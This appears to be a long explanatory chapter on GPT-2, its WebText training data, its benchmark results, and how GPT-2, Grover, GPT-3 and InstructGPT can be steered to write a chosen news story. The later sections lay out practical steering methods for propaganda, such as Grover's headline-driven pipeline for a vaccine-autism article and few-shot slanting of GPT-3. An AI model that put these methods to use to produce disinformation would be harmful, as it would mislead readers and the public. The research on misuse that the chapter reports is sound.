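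The filter probably raised the share of accurate text, since it brought in many established newspapers and kept out most of the gibberish in Common Crawl. But a model trained only to imitate text learns the newspapers' style, which recurs in thousands of articles, more reliably than facts that appear in only one. Better pages made GPT-2's prose more credible, but training on the printed text can't give a model the newspapers' practice of checking a story before they print it.

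### OpenWebText and the sites behind WebText

OpenAI never released all of WebText. It published a list of the 1,000 most frequent domains and released 250,000 documents that it had kept out of training, for research on detecting machine-written text. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020) published *OpenWebText*, an open reconstruction from Brown University. Gokaslan and Cohen also trained a copy of GPT-2 on it.

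The researchers who recreated WebText had to guess at its unpublished cleaning rules. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), they extracted the text with the Newspaper software, then removed pages that were not in English, near-duplicates, and documents of fewer than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes of text, almost the same size as WebText. EleutherAI later built a successor, *OpenWebText2*, which covers Reddit links up to April 2020. Its *WebText Background* page gives the lack of data after 2017 as one reason for the new version.

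OpenWebText is about the same size as WebText and a good guide to the kind of text in it, but it is not a copy. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared the two datasets in *RealToxicityPrompts* and found that only about 29% of the documents overlapped. The links came from different though overlapping periods, and the comparison counted only near-identical texts.

WebText's documents carry no web addresses, but OpenWebText's do, so Gehman and colleagues used the overlap between the two datasets to trace at least 2.3 million WebText documents to the sites that published them. They checked these sites against existing ratings of factual reliability. Of the documents in both datasets that had a rating, at least 12%, or 272,000, came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 had been posted in communities that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted without closing),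 including 40,000 from The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump.

These figures are minimums, because they cover only the documents that Gehman and colleagues could match. They show that GPT-2 trained on a substantial amount of material from unreliable publishers, alongside the BBC and Reuters, with no labels to distinguish them. They don't show how much of WebText is false, because sites with mixed reliability also publish plenty of accurate reports, and a New York Times article counts towards the 40,000 if somebody posted it on The_Donald.

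Gehman and colleagues also tested how strongly the training text affects the amount of toxic (rude or abusive) language in the output, which an automatic classifier can score. They gave the smallest GPT-2 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the prompts, at least one continuation was toxic. After further training on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in OpenWebText, the figure fell to 23%. The same amount of training on the most toxic documents raised it to 77%. A developer could in principle select training text for truth in the same way, but would first need a program that can tell true articles from false ones across millions of pages, which is much harder to build than a toxicity classifier.

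Other biases have similar origins. Solaiman and colleagues found that GPT-2 associated the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. Gehman and colleagues pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, so a filter based on their votes also determines whose writing the model imitates.

### Whether GPT-2 copies its training text

GPT-2's articles might sound like real news because the model was repeating real articles from WebText. The reporters at MIT Technology Review had suspected this of some samples. Radford and colleagues made several checks, starting with their own test scores, because a model may get a test passage right from memory if it also appears in the training data.

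The researchers looked for 8-grams, or runs of eight plain lower-case words, that WebText shared with six tests made up of news or Wikipedia text. To search WebText's 40 gigabytes quickly, they stored its 8-grams in Bloom filters, compact indexes that never miss a stored item but occasionally produce a false match. They kept the rate of false matches below one in 100 million. For comparison, they also checked each test against the training text that comes with it.

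| Test set | 8-grams also in the test's own training set | 8-grams also in WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 2.67% | 0.88% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.66% | 1.63% |
| enwik8 | 7.50% | 6.31% |
| text8 | 2.34% | 3.94% |
| WikiText-103 | 9.09% | 2.42% |
| One Billion Word | 13.19% | 3.75% |
| Average | 5.9% | 3.2% |

The test sets' overlap with WebText is between about 1% and 6%. On average, this is smaller than their overlap with the training sets earlier models used, though WikiText-2 and text8 are exceptions. Many of the matches are common phrases, but some are whole documents. About 15% of the news articles in one reading test were already in WebText, and GPT-2 scored about 3 points higher on those. Radford and colleagues concluded that overlap gives a small but consistent benefit, which is too small to explain GPT-2's results.

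The test of whether GPT-2 copied its training text is more relevant to false news. Radford and colleagues gave the model the openings of articles it had not trained on and compared its continuations with the real ones. In the real continuations, a median of 2.6% of the 8-grams (eight-word sequences) also appeared in the training text. Most of GPT-2's continuations had less than 1% overlap, and over 30% had none. GPT-2 repeated existing text less often than human writers did, so software that searches for copied passages would find almost nothing in a typical sample. The measure can't rule out close paraphrase, because changing one word in every eight is enough to avoid a match.

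GPT-2 memorises text that appears many times in its training data. The Gettysburg Address appears about 40 times in WebText. Given the speech's first sentence and a half, GPT-2 reproduces the rest if it always picks the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, it copies the speech for a while, then usually drifts into new text in Lincoln's style within 100 to 200 tokens.

GPT-2's performance on documents it was not trained on is also indirect evidence that it had not mainly memorised its training text. OpenAI kept some of WebText out of training, and a model that had mainly stored its training documents would predict them much better than the held-out ones. Radford and colleagues found similar performance on both, and it improved on both as the models got larger. This is the usual sign of underfitting, which means that a model has not yet learned all the regularities in its training text.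 Held-out text that duplicated training text could produce the same result, but the median overlap of 2.6% suggests that there was little duplication. Average performance over so many documents can also hide a few memorised speeches.

Underfitting mattered for OpenAI's forecast because GPT-2's predictions were still improving when OpenAI stopped training it. A larger model, or more training on the same pages, could therefore be expected to write better than GPT-2 did in 2019.

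### How developers select web pages now

Developers have since returned to Common Crawl, the source that OpenAI rejected. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a dataset built from 184.9 billion Common Crawl documents. Removing exact duplicates leaves 41.4 billion, and applying a blocklist of spam and adult sites leaves 39.1 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many as in WebText. The remaining documents are then selected for quality.

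Programs now make most of that selection. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), the 2024 project *DCLM* compared ways of filtering web text and found that filtering with a trained model mattered most. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of 245 billion raw pages, which the developers divided by subject before filtering. The usual rules of thumb would have discarded 80 to 88% of the text on science, code and mathematics, so the developers trained separate quality classifiers for general English, science and code. Like the earlier minimum of 3 karma, a high quality score does not guarantee that a page is accurate, because a false page can be well written.

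Some researchers select pages even earlier, before a crawler fetches them. *Craw4LLM*, a 2025 method that the same survey covers, uses a model to score links by their likely value for training. It achieved over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while crawling only 21% of the addresses.

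## GPT-2 against models trained on one kind of text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a mixture of web pages, while most competing models in 2019 were trained on a single collection, such as Wikipedia articles or news reports. OpenAI announced that GPT-2 beat these specialised models on their own material, naming Wikipedia, news and books. The scores support the claim for Wikipedia and books but are mixed for news. If the claim fully held for news, nobody who wanted machine-written news would need to collect news articles first.

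### Perplexity

The usual measure for such comparisons is perplexity. A researcher runs the model over a text and records the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. *A Generalized Language Model in Tensor Space* (2019) gives the formula:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(wᵢ))

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability of the ith word given the words before it, n is the number of words, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all the words.

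Suppose a report begins "Congress returned" and continues "on Monday amid protests", and a model gives those last four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −2.30 and −1.61, which average −1.50. Perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average, or about 4.5. A model that always spread its probability evenly over four or five words would score about the same. One very bad prediction can raise perplexity a lot. If the probability of "protests" were 0.002 instead of 0.2, the perplexity would be about 14.

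GPT-2 predicts tokens, which may be parts of words. Radford and colleagues therefore added up its log-probabilities for a whole test text and divided by the number of words, so its perplexity can be compared with that of models that predict whole words.

### Eight datasets and seven records

Each standard language modelling dataset has one part for training and another for testing. The models that held the records had trained on the first part, so they had already adapted to the subjects, style and formatting of the second. GPT-2 had not trained on the first part, and Radford and colleagues ran it on the test text without changing any of its parameters, which researchers call zero-shot testing.

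| Test | Text | Measure | Previous record | Largest GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Wall Street Journal | Perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia | Perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 |
| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 |
| enwik8 | Wikipedia, unprocessed | Bits per byte | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| text8 | Wikipedia, letters and spaces only | Bits per character | 1.08 | 0.98 |
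| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Children's books | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Children's Book Test, names | Children's books | Accuracy | 82.3% | 89.05% |
| LAMBADA | Novels | Perplexity | 99.8 | 8.63 |
| One Billion Word | News sentences | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 |

Lower is better for perplexity and bits, and higher is better for accuracy. In the Children's Book Test, a model picks a missing word from ten choices. People get 96% of the common nouns and 92% of the names right.

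Bits per character express the same probabilities as base-2 logarithms, so small differences in bits can be fairly large differences in perplexity. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) estimates perplexity on Penn Treebank, where words average 5.6 characters, as about 2^(5.6 × bits per character). At that word length, GPT-2's lead of 0.06 bits per character on enwik8 would mean a perplexity about a fifth lower.

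The Children's Book Test takes up two rows, so the table covers eight datasets. GPT-2 set a record on all of them except One Billion Word, which accounts for the "7 out of 8" in the paper's abstract. The table in OpenAI's announcement included only the record results, so its readers did not learn that GPT-2 had fallen short on One Billion Word.

GPT-2's seven wins are not independent evidence, because four of them were on text from Wikipedia: WikiText-2, WikiText-103, enwik8 and text8. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 also have the same 60 test articles, according to *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016), which introduced both. Of the other three wins, two were on books and one was on news, as was GPT-2's only loss.

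### Why breadth can beat specialisation

GPT-2 did best against specialized models that had little training text. This pattern is fairly clear in the four perplexity tests that come with their own training text.

| Test | Words or tokens in its training part | GPT-2's perplexity compared with the specialist's |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | 23% lower |
| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million | 53% lower |
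| WikiText-103 | 103 million | 4% lower |
| One Billion Word | 829 million | 93% higher |

The two WikiText rows come close to a controlled experiment, because they use the same test articles and differ only in vocabulary. With 50 times as much training text, the specialists' best score improved from 39.14 to 18.3, while GPT-2's hardly changed. But the WikiText-103 specialist also had a newer design and 257 million parameters, compared with the other's 35 million, so the extra text can't explain the whole improvement.

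A model trained only on Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles, has to learn English grammar, vocabulary and whatever it can about the world from a training set about as long as ten novels. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, which has more than 6 billion words. Most of what helps a model predict a Wall Street Journal article is true of English prose generally, so GPT-2 can learn it from WebText.

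Rare words are a good example of the problem. *FRAGE* (Gong, He and colleagues, 2018), which held the records on Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 before GPT-2, studied how models represent words that seldom occur in training. Training adjusts the numbers that represent a word mostly when that word occurs, so a rare word's numbers stay near their starting values. In one model, the closest neighbours of "Peking" included "quickest" and "multicellular", while "Beijing" was far away. More than half of the rare words were nouns, including the names of companies and cities, which a model needs to write news. The paper's remedy lowered perplexity on Penn Treebank from 47.69 to 46.54. GPT-2, with far more examples of each rare word and 64 times as many parameters, reached 35.76.

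The specialist models set both records with the help of a technique that GPT-2 did not use. In this technique, which *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) describes, a model keeps adjusting its parameters during the test, learning from each stretch of text after predicting it. Without it, Gong and colleagues' perplexities were 53.31 on Penn Treebank and 59.73 on WikiText-2.

The Wikipedia results are the best evidence that training on varied text helps, since OpenAI had removed every Wikipedia page from WebText. GPT-2 evidently learned enough from other websites, which describe the same people, places and battles in similar prose. But the model also had to be large. On WikiText-103, all three smaller versions of GPT-2 scored worse than the specialist model, including one with three times as many parameters as the specialist.

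### How secure the wins are

Several of these datasets contain text of a kind rarely found on websites. The version of Penn Treebank that researchers use has no capital letters or punctuation. The letter N replaces every number, and a marker for "unknown" replaces every word outside the 10,000 most frequent. That marker occurs only 26 times in the 40 gigabytes of WebText, so GPT-2 would give it a tiny probability, which would worsen the model's perplexity each time the marker appeared.

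To reduce this effect, Radford and colleagues wrote de-tokenizers, reversible rules that turn the test text back into something more like ordinary English. They found that these improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, and described them as a simple form of adaptation to the dataset. Without them, GPT-2 would still have led on Penn Treebank, where its lead was 10.8 points, and on WikiText-2, where it was 20.8 points. Its lead on WikiText-103 was only 0.8 points, so it would probably have lost there and led on six of the eight datasets.

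The adjusted scores are the better guide for someone who uses GPT-2 to write articles and doesn't care how well it predicts disconnected punctuation. But if the aim is to test every model under the same rules, the adjustment slightly favors GPT-2.

Some test text also appeared in WebText, though too little to explain the results overall. The clearest case was Rudyard Kipling's *The Jungle Book*, one of the test books in the Children's Book Test, so Radford and colleagues reported scores on a separate set of books.

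### The two news tests

Penn Treebank and One Billion Word both consist of news. GPT-2 beat the record on Penn Treebank by a wide margin, but fell short of the record on One Billion Word by an even wider margin.

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues built the dataset for *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) from a large public collection of news text. They deleted duplicate sentences, which cut the text from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion, and shuffled the rest. A typical sentence is "At least 101 people were killed in the blasts," and the sentences before and after it come from unrelated stories.

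GPT-2's perplexity of 42.16 is about what specialized models had reached in 2013, when Chelba and colleagues got 43.8 by combining several. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported the record of 21.8, with a model that had roughly half as many parameters as GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 scored 75.20, worse than the 67.6 of one of the 2013 n-gram models, which used only the previous four words.

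Radford and colleagues thought the result was probably due to One Billion Word having the most training text of the eight datasets and to the shuffling of its sentences, which "removes all long-range structure". The second explanation is plausible because GPT-2 can draw on several hundred previous words, but in this test nothing before the current sentence helps. Chelba and colleagues had themselves warned that the benchmark was unsuitable for models that use context across sentences.

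However, shuffling deprives every model of the same information. Dai and colleagues designed Transformer-XL for long contexts, so it stores and reuses its calculations for earlier text, yet it still set the record on One Billion Word. Shuffling can explain why GPT-2 lost an advantage, but it doesn't really explain why GPT-2's perplexity was almost twice as high as Transformer-XL's. GPT-2 may also have done badly because it had learned from connected pages, where the previous sentence is usually relevant, but Radford and colleagues did not test this.

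The amount of training text seems the better explanation. It fits the pattern in the WikiText results, and the One Billion Word specialist models were trained on 829 million words of the same kind of sentences they were tested on.

The age of the news also matters. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained models of identical design on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020, using 10 gigabytes for each. The models trained on later pages were worse at predicting One Billion Word, whose sentences date from 2011 or earlier. WebText includes links up to the end of 2017, so GPT-2 presumably scored somewhat worse on One Billion Word because the people and events in the news had changed. But age can't be decisive on its own, because GPT-2 beat the specialized models on Penn Treebank, whose articles are from the late 1980s.

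*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports a test on complete, unshuffled news articles published in April 2019. It compared the two smallest versions of GPT-2 with Grover, a model of the same design and sizes trained only on news. Grover's perplexity was more than 5 points lower at both sizes, so GPT-2 also does worse than a specialist when the long-range structure is intact. Grover had other advantages too, because its training text was three times as large as WebText and continued up to the month before the test. The largest versions of both models might have done better.

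OpenAI's claim about news is thus true when GPT-2 is compared with models trained only on news that had under a million words to learn from, but false when those models had plenty. GPT-2's users did not have to collect news articles, but an organisation that could collect millions of them could train a model of the same size that imitated news better.

GPT-2's broad training data also let it write in many styles, an advantage that perplexity doesn't measure. It could switch from a news report to a product review or an angry blog post when the prompt changed, which is useful to anyone who wants a false story to appear in several places at once. Dai and colleagues reported that Transformer-XL, trained only on WikiText-103, could write fairly coherent articles of thousands of tokens, but those articles would all read like Wikipedia.

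### Good predictions and weak answers

A model with a record perplexity is not necessarily the most accurate, because perplexity averages over all the words in a text, and only a few of them carry its facts. Suppose two models predict 19 words of a 20-word sentence equally well. The remaining word, the only one that matters to a fact-checker, is the name of the town where a bomb went off. If one model gives that word a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.05, the second model's perplexity for the sentence is only 12% higher.

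Ngo and colleagues made a related objection to One Billion Word, arguing that it encourages developers to build models that write in the style of news "without any regard for factuality". The same is true of any test that scores a model only on predicting news text.

GPT-2's results on tasks show how much the two abilities can differ. In CoQA, a model reads a passage and answers a series of questions about it, some of which depend on earlier ones (for example, "Why?"). GPT-2 scored 55 on F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match those of a human answer. This equalled or beat three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. The best specialised system was approaching the human score of 89. Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name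 from the passage.

GPT-2 did much worse when it had no passage to consult. It correctly answered only 4.1% of the factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. For example, it answered "Montana" when asked which US state forms the western boundary of Montana. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where", which gets 1% right. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions as GPT-2 and got 14 right.

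GPT-2's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles barely beat three random sentences. Copying the first three sentences of each article gave a ROUGE average of 31.6, about 10 points more than GPT-2's and close to the best specialised system's 32.8. Reporters put the most important facts at the top, but GPT-2's summaries often focused on material near the end. Although GPT-2 can write an opening paragraph that looks right, it was poor at identifying the main point of an existing report.

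GPT-2 got 70.7% right on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. The test has only 273 questions, so the improvement amounts to about 19 questions.

The prose in a GPT-2 news report is likely to be much better than the facts. An honest publisher would have to check every name, date and figure, which might take longer than writing the report. But someone producing false news puts the central falsehood in the prompt and needs to check only the details that might reveal that the story is false.

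### Generalists and specialists by 2026

Large-scale general training has since become the dominant method for language models, which have practically unlimited text to learn from, according to *Borrowed Models & Synthetic Pre-Training* (2026). The advantage of general training is less clear in other fields. The same paper cites a study in which training on about 2 million medical ultrasound images gave better results than training on over 140 million ordinary photographs.

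Most recent comparisons of general and specialised language models come from medicine. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that general models consistently beat specialised medical ones on clinical cases. The general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, although the medical models did well for their size. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reported that general models such as Claude and Gemini also did better than dedicated medical tools in a *Nature Medicine* study.

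Extra training on a subject can even make a model worse at it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. The fine-tuned version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, experts preferred the answers of OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, to those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In at least two of the study's analyses, OpenEvidence got its highest ratings for the quality of its sources. Its advantage may therefore come more from the documents it can look up than from how its developers trained the underlying model.

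A case from finance depends more directly on training. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI, Claude и Gemini уступили специализированной модели в финансовом анализе*, reported that the hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab had fine-tuned an openly available model, which then beat leading commercial models at financial analysis. This model began as a general one, unlike specialist models of the 2019 kind, which were trained only on one collection of text.

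*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) examined when best to add specialised text. Developers usually train a model on general web pages and then fine-tune it on the specialised text. The researchers instead mixed a small share of that text into the general training from the start, repeating it as needed, and then fine-tuned the model as usual. In one setup, the specialised text made up 5% of the training tokens and the model trained on it about 33 times. This improved the final model more than longer general training or additional parameters did. If the same is true of news, the best way to imitate one newspaper would be to train a model on its archive and the general web together.

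## Making a model write a chosen news story

A model that imitates a newspaper very well can still be useless to a propagandist who can't control what story it writes. A campaign needs a particular claim about a particular person, in a style that suits the supposed outlet, and may later need the same claim in different words. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that large language models were "becoming increasingly easy to steer". But Zellers and colleagues, who built a news-writing model that spring, thought that models like GPT-2 wrote realistic text but gave the user little control over it.

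### Openings and selection

To get a particular news story from GPT-2, a user had to write the first lines and could then discard any continuations that went wrong. Asking for the story did not work, because GPT-2 treated a request such as "Write an article accusing the mayor of fraud" as the start of a document and might continue it with more requests or a forum thread about the mayor.

A longer opening gives the user more control over the story. Solaiman and colleagues use the term "context forcing" for giving GPT-2 a long passage in the right style and on the right topic. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a 700-token prompt leaves room for about 240 words before the model starts to lose the beginning of the prompt. Zellers and colleagues call prompting with an opening heavy-handed, because the opening may not convey what the user wants and a person still has to write it.

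Generating many continuations and selecting the best can partly make up for a lack of control over what the model writes. In their study of readers' reactions to GPT-2, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University prompted it with the first paragraph or two of a New York Times article. They generated 20 continuations with each version of the model and kept the three or four most readable. If one continuation in ten is both readable and on message, a batch of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the story must also make a specific allegation, and only one continuation in a hundred meets all the requirements, the chance falls to 18%. Selection is therefore a reasonable way to get a story with the right general message, but an editor who needs a precise claim would do better to type it in.

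### Fine-tuning on an ideology

Fine-tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. In a study published with Solaiman and colleagues' report, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested it on extremist propaganda. They collected manifestos, speeches and political books for white supremacy, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each ideology's texts.

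The researchers gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is". They used the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, did this three times, and joined the four pieces to see whether the model kept to its theme. They generated about 50 such texts with each copy.

Ideology is hard to score, so the researchers measured vocabulary. One method identified words that were common in one copy's output and rare in the others'. These words matched the ideology of that copy's training texts, whereas the original GPT-2's distinctive words covered a wide mix of subjects. The researchers also used a program to sort the outputs into four groups by wording, and the groups largely matched the four ideologies. In a further analysis, however, the right-wing texts did not form an obvious group.

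OpenAI took this as proof that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. The study does show that a modest collection of texts can give the model a consistent political vocabulary, but the output doesn't always argue for the intended ideology. One output from the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual targets, apparently because one of the manifestos quotes anti-Christian arguments to rebut them. The sample printed from the anarchist copy reads like a newspaper column on income inequality and asserts that inequality is higher where the left governs.

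Fine-tuning was also slow and inflexible. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, recalled that it had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered rented machine. The model's output then always sounded like a manifesto, whatever the prompt, and a user who wanted a different ideology had to fine-tune again on new texts. Fine-tuning can give a false news story an outlook and a tone, but the user still has to supply the claim in the prompt.

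### How Grover works

Zellers and colleagues designed Grover to take the claim directly, as a headline. The name stands for "Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records", metadata being the details that accompany an article. Grover treats a news article as five fields and models their joint probability:

p(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

The domain is the outlet's web address, which the model uses to choose a style. GPT-2 was trained on plain text, in which headlines were not labeled. Grover was trained on articles with labeled fields, so it could learn how each field relates to the others.

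An ordinary language model works through a text in one fixed order. If the order is domain, date, authors, headline and body, the model can write a body when it has all the other fields. But if the author is missing, it has to average over everyone who might have written the article, which takes far too much computation. It has the same problem writing a headline for a finished body. Training on every order would solve this, but five fields can be ordered in 120 ways.

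Grover's training splits each article's fields at random into two groups. The model predicts the first group and then the second, keeping the standard order within each. Since each field can be in either group, there are only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements to learn. Training also drops individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover learns to work from incomplete details.

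Markers show where each field starts and ends. To get a particular field, the software gives Grover the fields it already has, followed by the marker that opens the missing one, and samples tokens until the closing marker appears. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants an article claiming that vaccines cause autism:

1. The user supplies a domain, a date and a headline that makes the claim.
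2. Grover writes the body.
3. Grover makes up an author to go with it.
4. Grover replaces the user's headline with one that suits the article better.

Zellers and colleagues trained the largest Grover, which is the same size as the largest GPT-2, on 120 gigabytes of articles from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed. Training took two weeks and cost about $25,000, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000. They considered these costs well within the reach of a real propagandist.

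When Grover had the other fields, its perplexity on the bodies of new articles was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than without them. The largest version reached 8.7. The improvement is fairly small because most words in an article depend more on the sentences around them than on the headline. A lower perplexity is weak evidence of whether Grover makes the claim the user asked for.

### How people rated Grover's propaganda

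Zellers and colleagues tested how convincing the articles were by comparing four kinds: real news, Grover's news, human-written propaganda and Grover's propaganda. The real news came from seven mainstream outlets, including Reuters and the Guardian. The human-written propaganda came from five sites known for propaganda or misinformation, including Infowars and Natural News. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated 100 articles of each kind, with three workers per article. They scored each article from 1 to 3 on its style, whether its content made sense, and whether it seemed to come from a trustworthy source.

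The human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 for trustworthiness and Grover's averaged 2.42, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Raising nearly one rating in four by a point would have the same effect. But for ordinary news, Grover's articles scored lower than those of human journalists.

Grover "rewrote" propaganda, as Zellers and colleagues describe it, by writing a new article from the original's metadata, without its text, and then revising the headline. For example, it wrote a piece in the style of the Huffington Post under a Natural News headline about the dangers of fluoride in drinking water. The piece scored 2.7 for trustworthiness, compared with 1.7 for the original. The original breaks off partway through to advertise a mouthwash. Grover's version cites the US Geological Survey and sounds much more like a newspaper, though it warns about a "fluoride vaccine", which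 does not exist.

At least in this pair, Grover's advantage may have come partly from the change of outlet. A competent human writer imitating the Huffington Post might have gained as much over Natural News, but the experiment did not include one. The researchers also acknowledged that the trustworthiness question mainly measures style, and they did not ask the workers whether they now believed that fluoride was dangerous.

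Grover might have scored well because it ignored the headline and wrote something more sensible. To check this, the researchers had workers rate how well each article matched its headline, again from 1 to 3. Human propaganda scored 2.85 and Grover's scored 2.64, so Grover mostly kept to the subject, though less closely than people did.

Grover could drift far from a headline, even with ordinary news. In one printed example, the Guardian's headline was "Timing of May's 'festival of Britain' risks Irish anger", but Grover's article is about a conference on Brexit and mentions neither a festival nor Irish anger. The workers still gave it full marks for style and content. A propagandist could rely on Grover for the topic and tone, but would have to read the article to check whether it made the intended accusation.

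### Reliable news or flexible text

Solaiman and colleagues judged that Grover generated believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, but that GPT-2's more general training could make it easier to misuse in other ways. This seems right, although no experiment had people rate the two models' articles side by side. The main evidence is that Grover has lower perplexity on news and that its users can specify the outlet and headline.

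Grover could also write more than news reports, because the news sites it was trained on publish many kinds of writing. Zellers and colleagues used it to produce a column in the style of the economist Paul Krugman and a review of a *Sharknado* film. GPT-2 had the advantage in text that newspapers don't print, such as forum comments, product reviews and the manifestos the Middlebury researchers generated. The two models are harder to compare because anyone with enough articles could fine-tune GPT-2 to write news. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two such models.

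Other developers were working on ways to control what a model wrote at the same time. Salesforce's CTRL had "control codes", which a user put in the prompt to get, for instance, a news story or a review. One of its developers was Richard Socher, who had dismissed OpenAI's warning about fake news. Another 2019 method, Plug and Play, steered a large language model with a second, usually smaller model, so the large one didn't have to be retrained.

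### Examples in the prompt

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, made most of these techniques unnecessary. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and a user could steer it by putting a few examples in the prompt. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The model continues the text that contains the examples, and the most probable continuation is another text of the same kind.

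*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes a way to make the model write a chosen news story. News made up a smaller share of GPT-3's training text than of GPT-2's, and when given the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often treated it as a tweet and generated replies. The researchers instead put three complete news articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of the article they wanted. GPT-3 then reliably produced a news article of about 200 words.

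GPT-3's articles did not always match the titles it was given. One title was "Star's Tux Promise Draws Megyn Kelly's Sarcasm", and the subtitle explained that the actor Joaquin Phoenix had pledged "to not change for each awards event", meaning that he would wear the same tuxedo all season. GPT-3's article had the right people and subject, but it treated the pledge as a promise to stay true to himself and had Phoenix arrive at the Golden Globes with a paper bag over his head. In 2020, professional threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted still thought that methods for controlling what language models write were "at a very early stage".

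McGuffie and Newhouse repeated their work on extremism with GPT-3 and reached a more worrying conclusion. When they asked it factual questions about a conspiracy theory, it gave mostly neutral, accurate answers. When they put three slanted question-and-answer pairs before the same questions, it answered as a believer would. Adding these examples took seconds, while getting the same effect from GPT-2 had taken hours of fine-tuning. GPT-3 could also write coherent Russian from an English description, whereas GPT-2 was of little use outside English. No one independently rated the outputs, but McGuffie and Newhouse limited cherry-picking by printing only first or second attempts.

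*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers tasks closer to news writing. GPT-3 was good at turning a headline into a story with a chosen worldview, and fine-tuning made the results more consistent. It did reasonably well at rewriting real news articles to support a different conclusion, though CSET warned that it tested this only on a small scale. Rewriting goes considerably beyond what Grover could do, because the user can keep most of a true story and change only what it implies. In CSET's tests, GPT-3 worked best when a skilled person wrote the prompts and edited the output.

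### Writing to order

Few-shot prompting still relies on continuation, so the user has to construct a text in which the desired story would naturally come next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to respond to a plain request. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

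1. A team of 40 contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings.
3. The researchers used the second model's predictions as a score and adjusted GPT-3's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

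The contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest GPT-2, to the full GPT-3. A model therefore does not need to be enormous to follow instructions, and much of what GPT-2 lacked was the right training after it had learned to predict text.

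InstructGPT also kept more closely to material that the user supplied. In tasks such as summarising, where a response should use only information from the prompt, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is as useful to someone who supplies a false account and wants the article to match it as it is to an honest editor. Ouyang and colleagues listed a failure to notice false premises in instructions among the model's weaknesses, but this is unlikely to hinder a propagandist.

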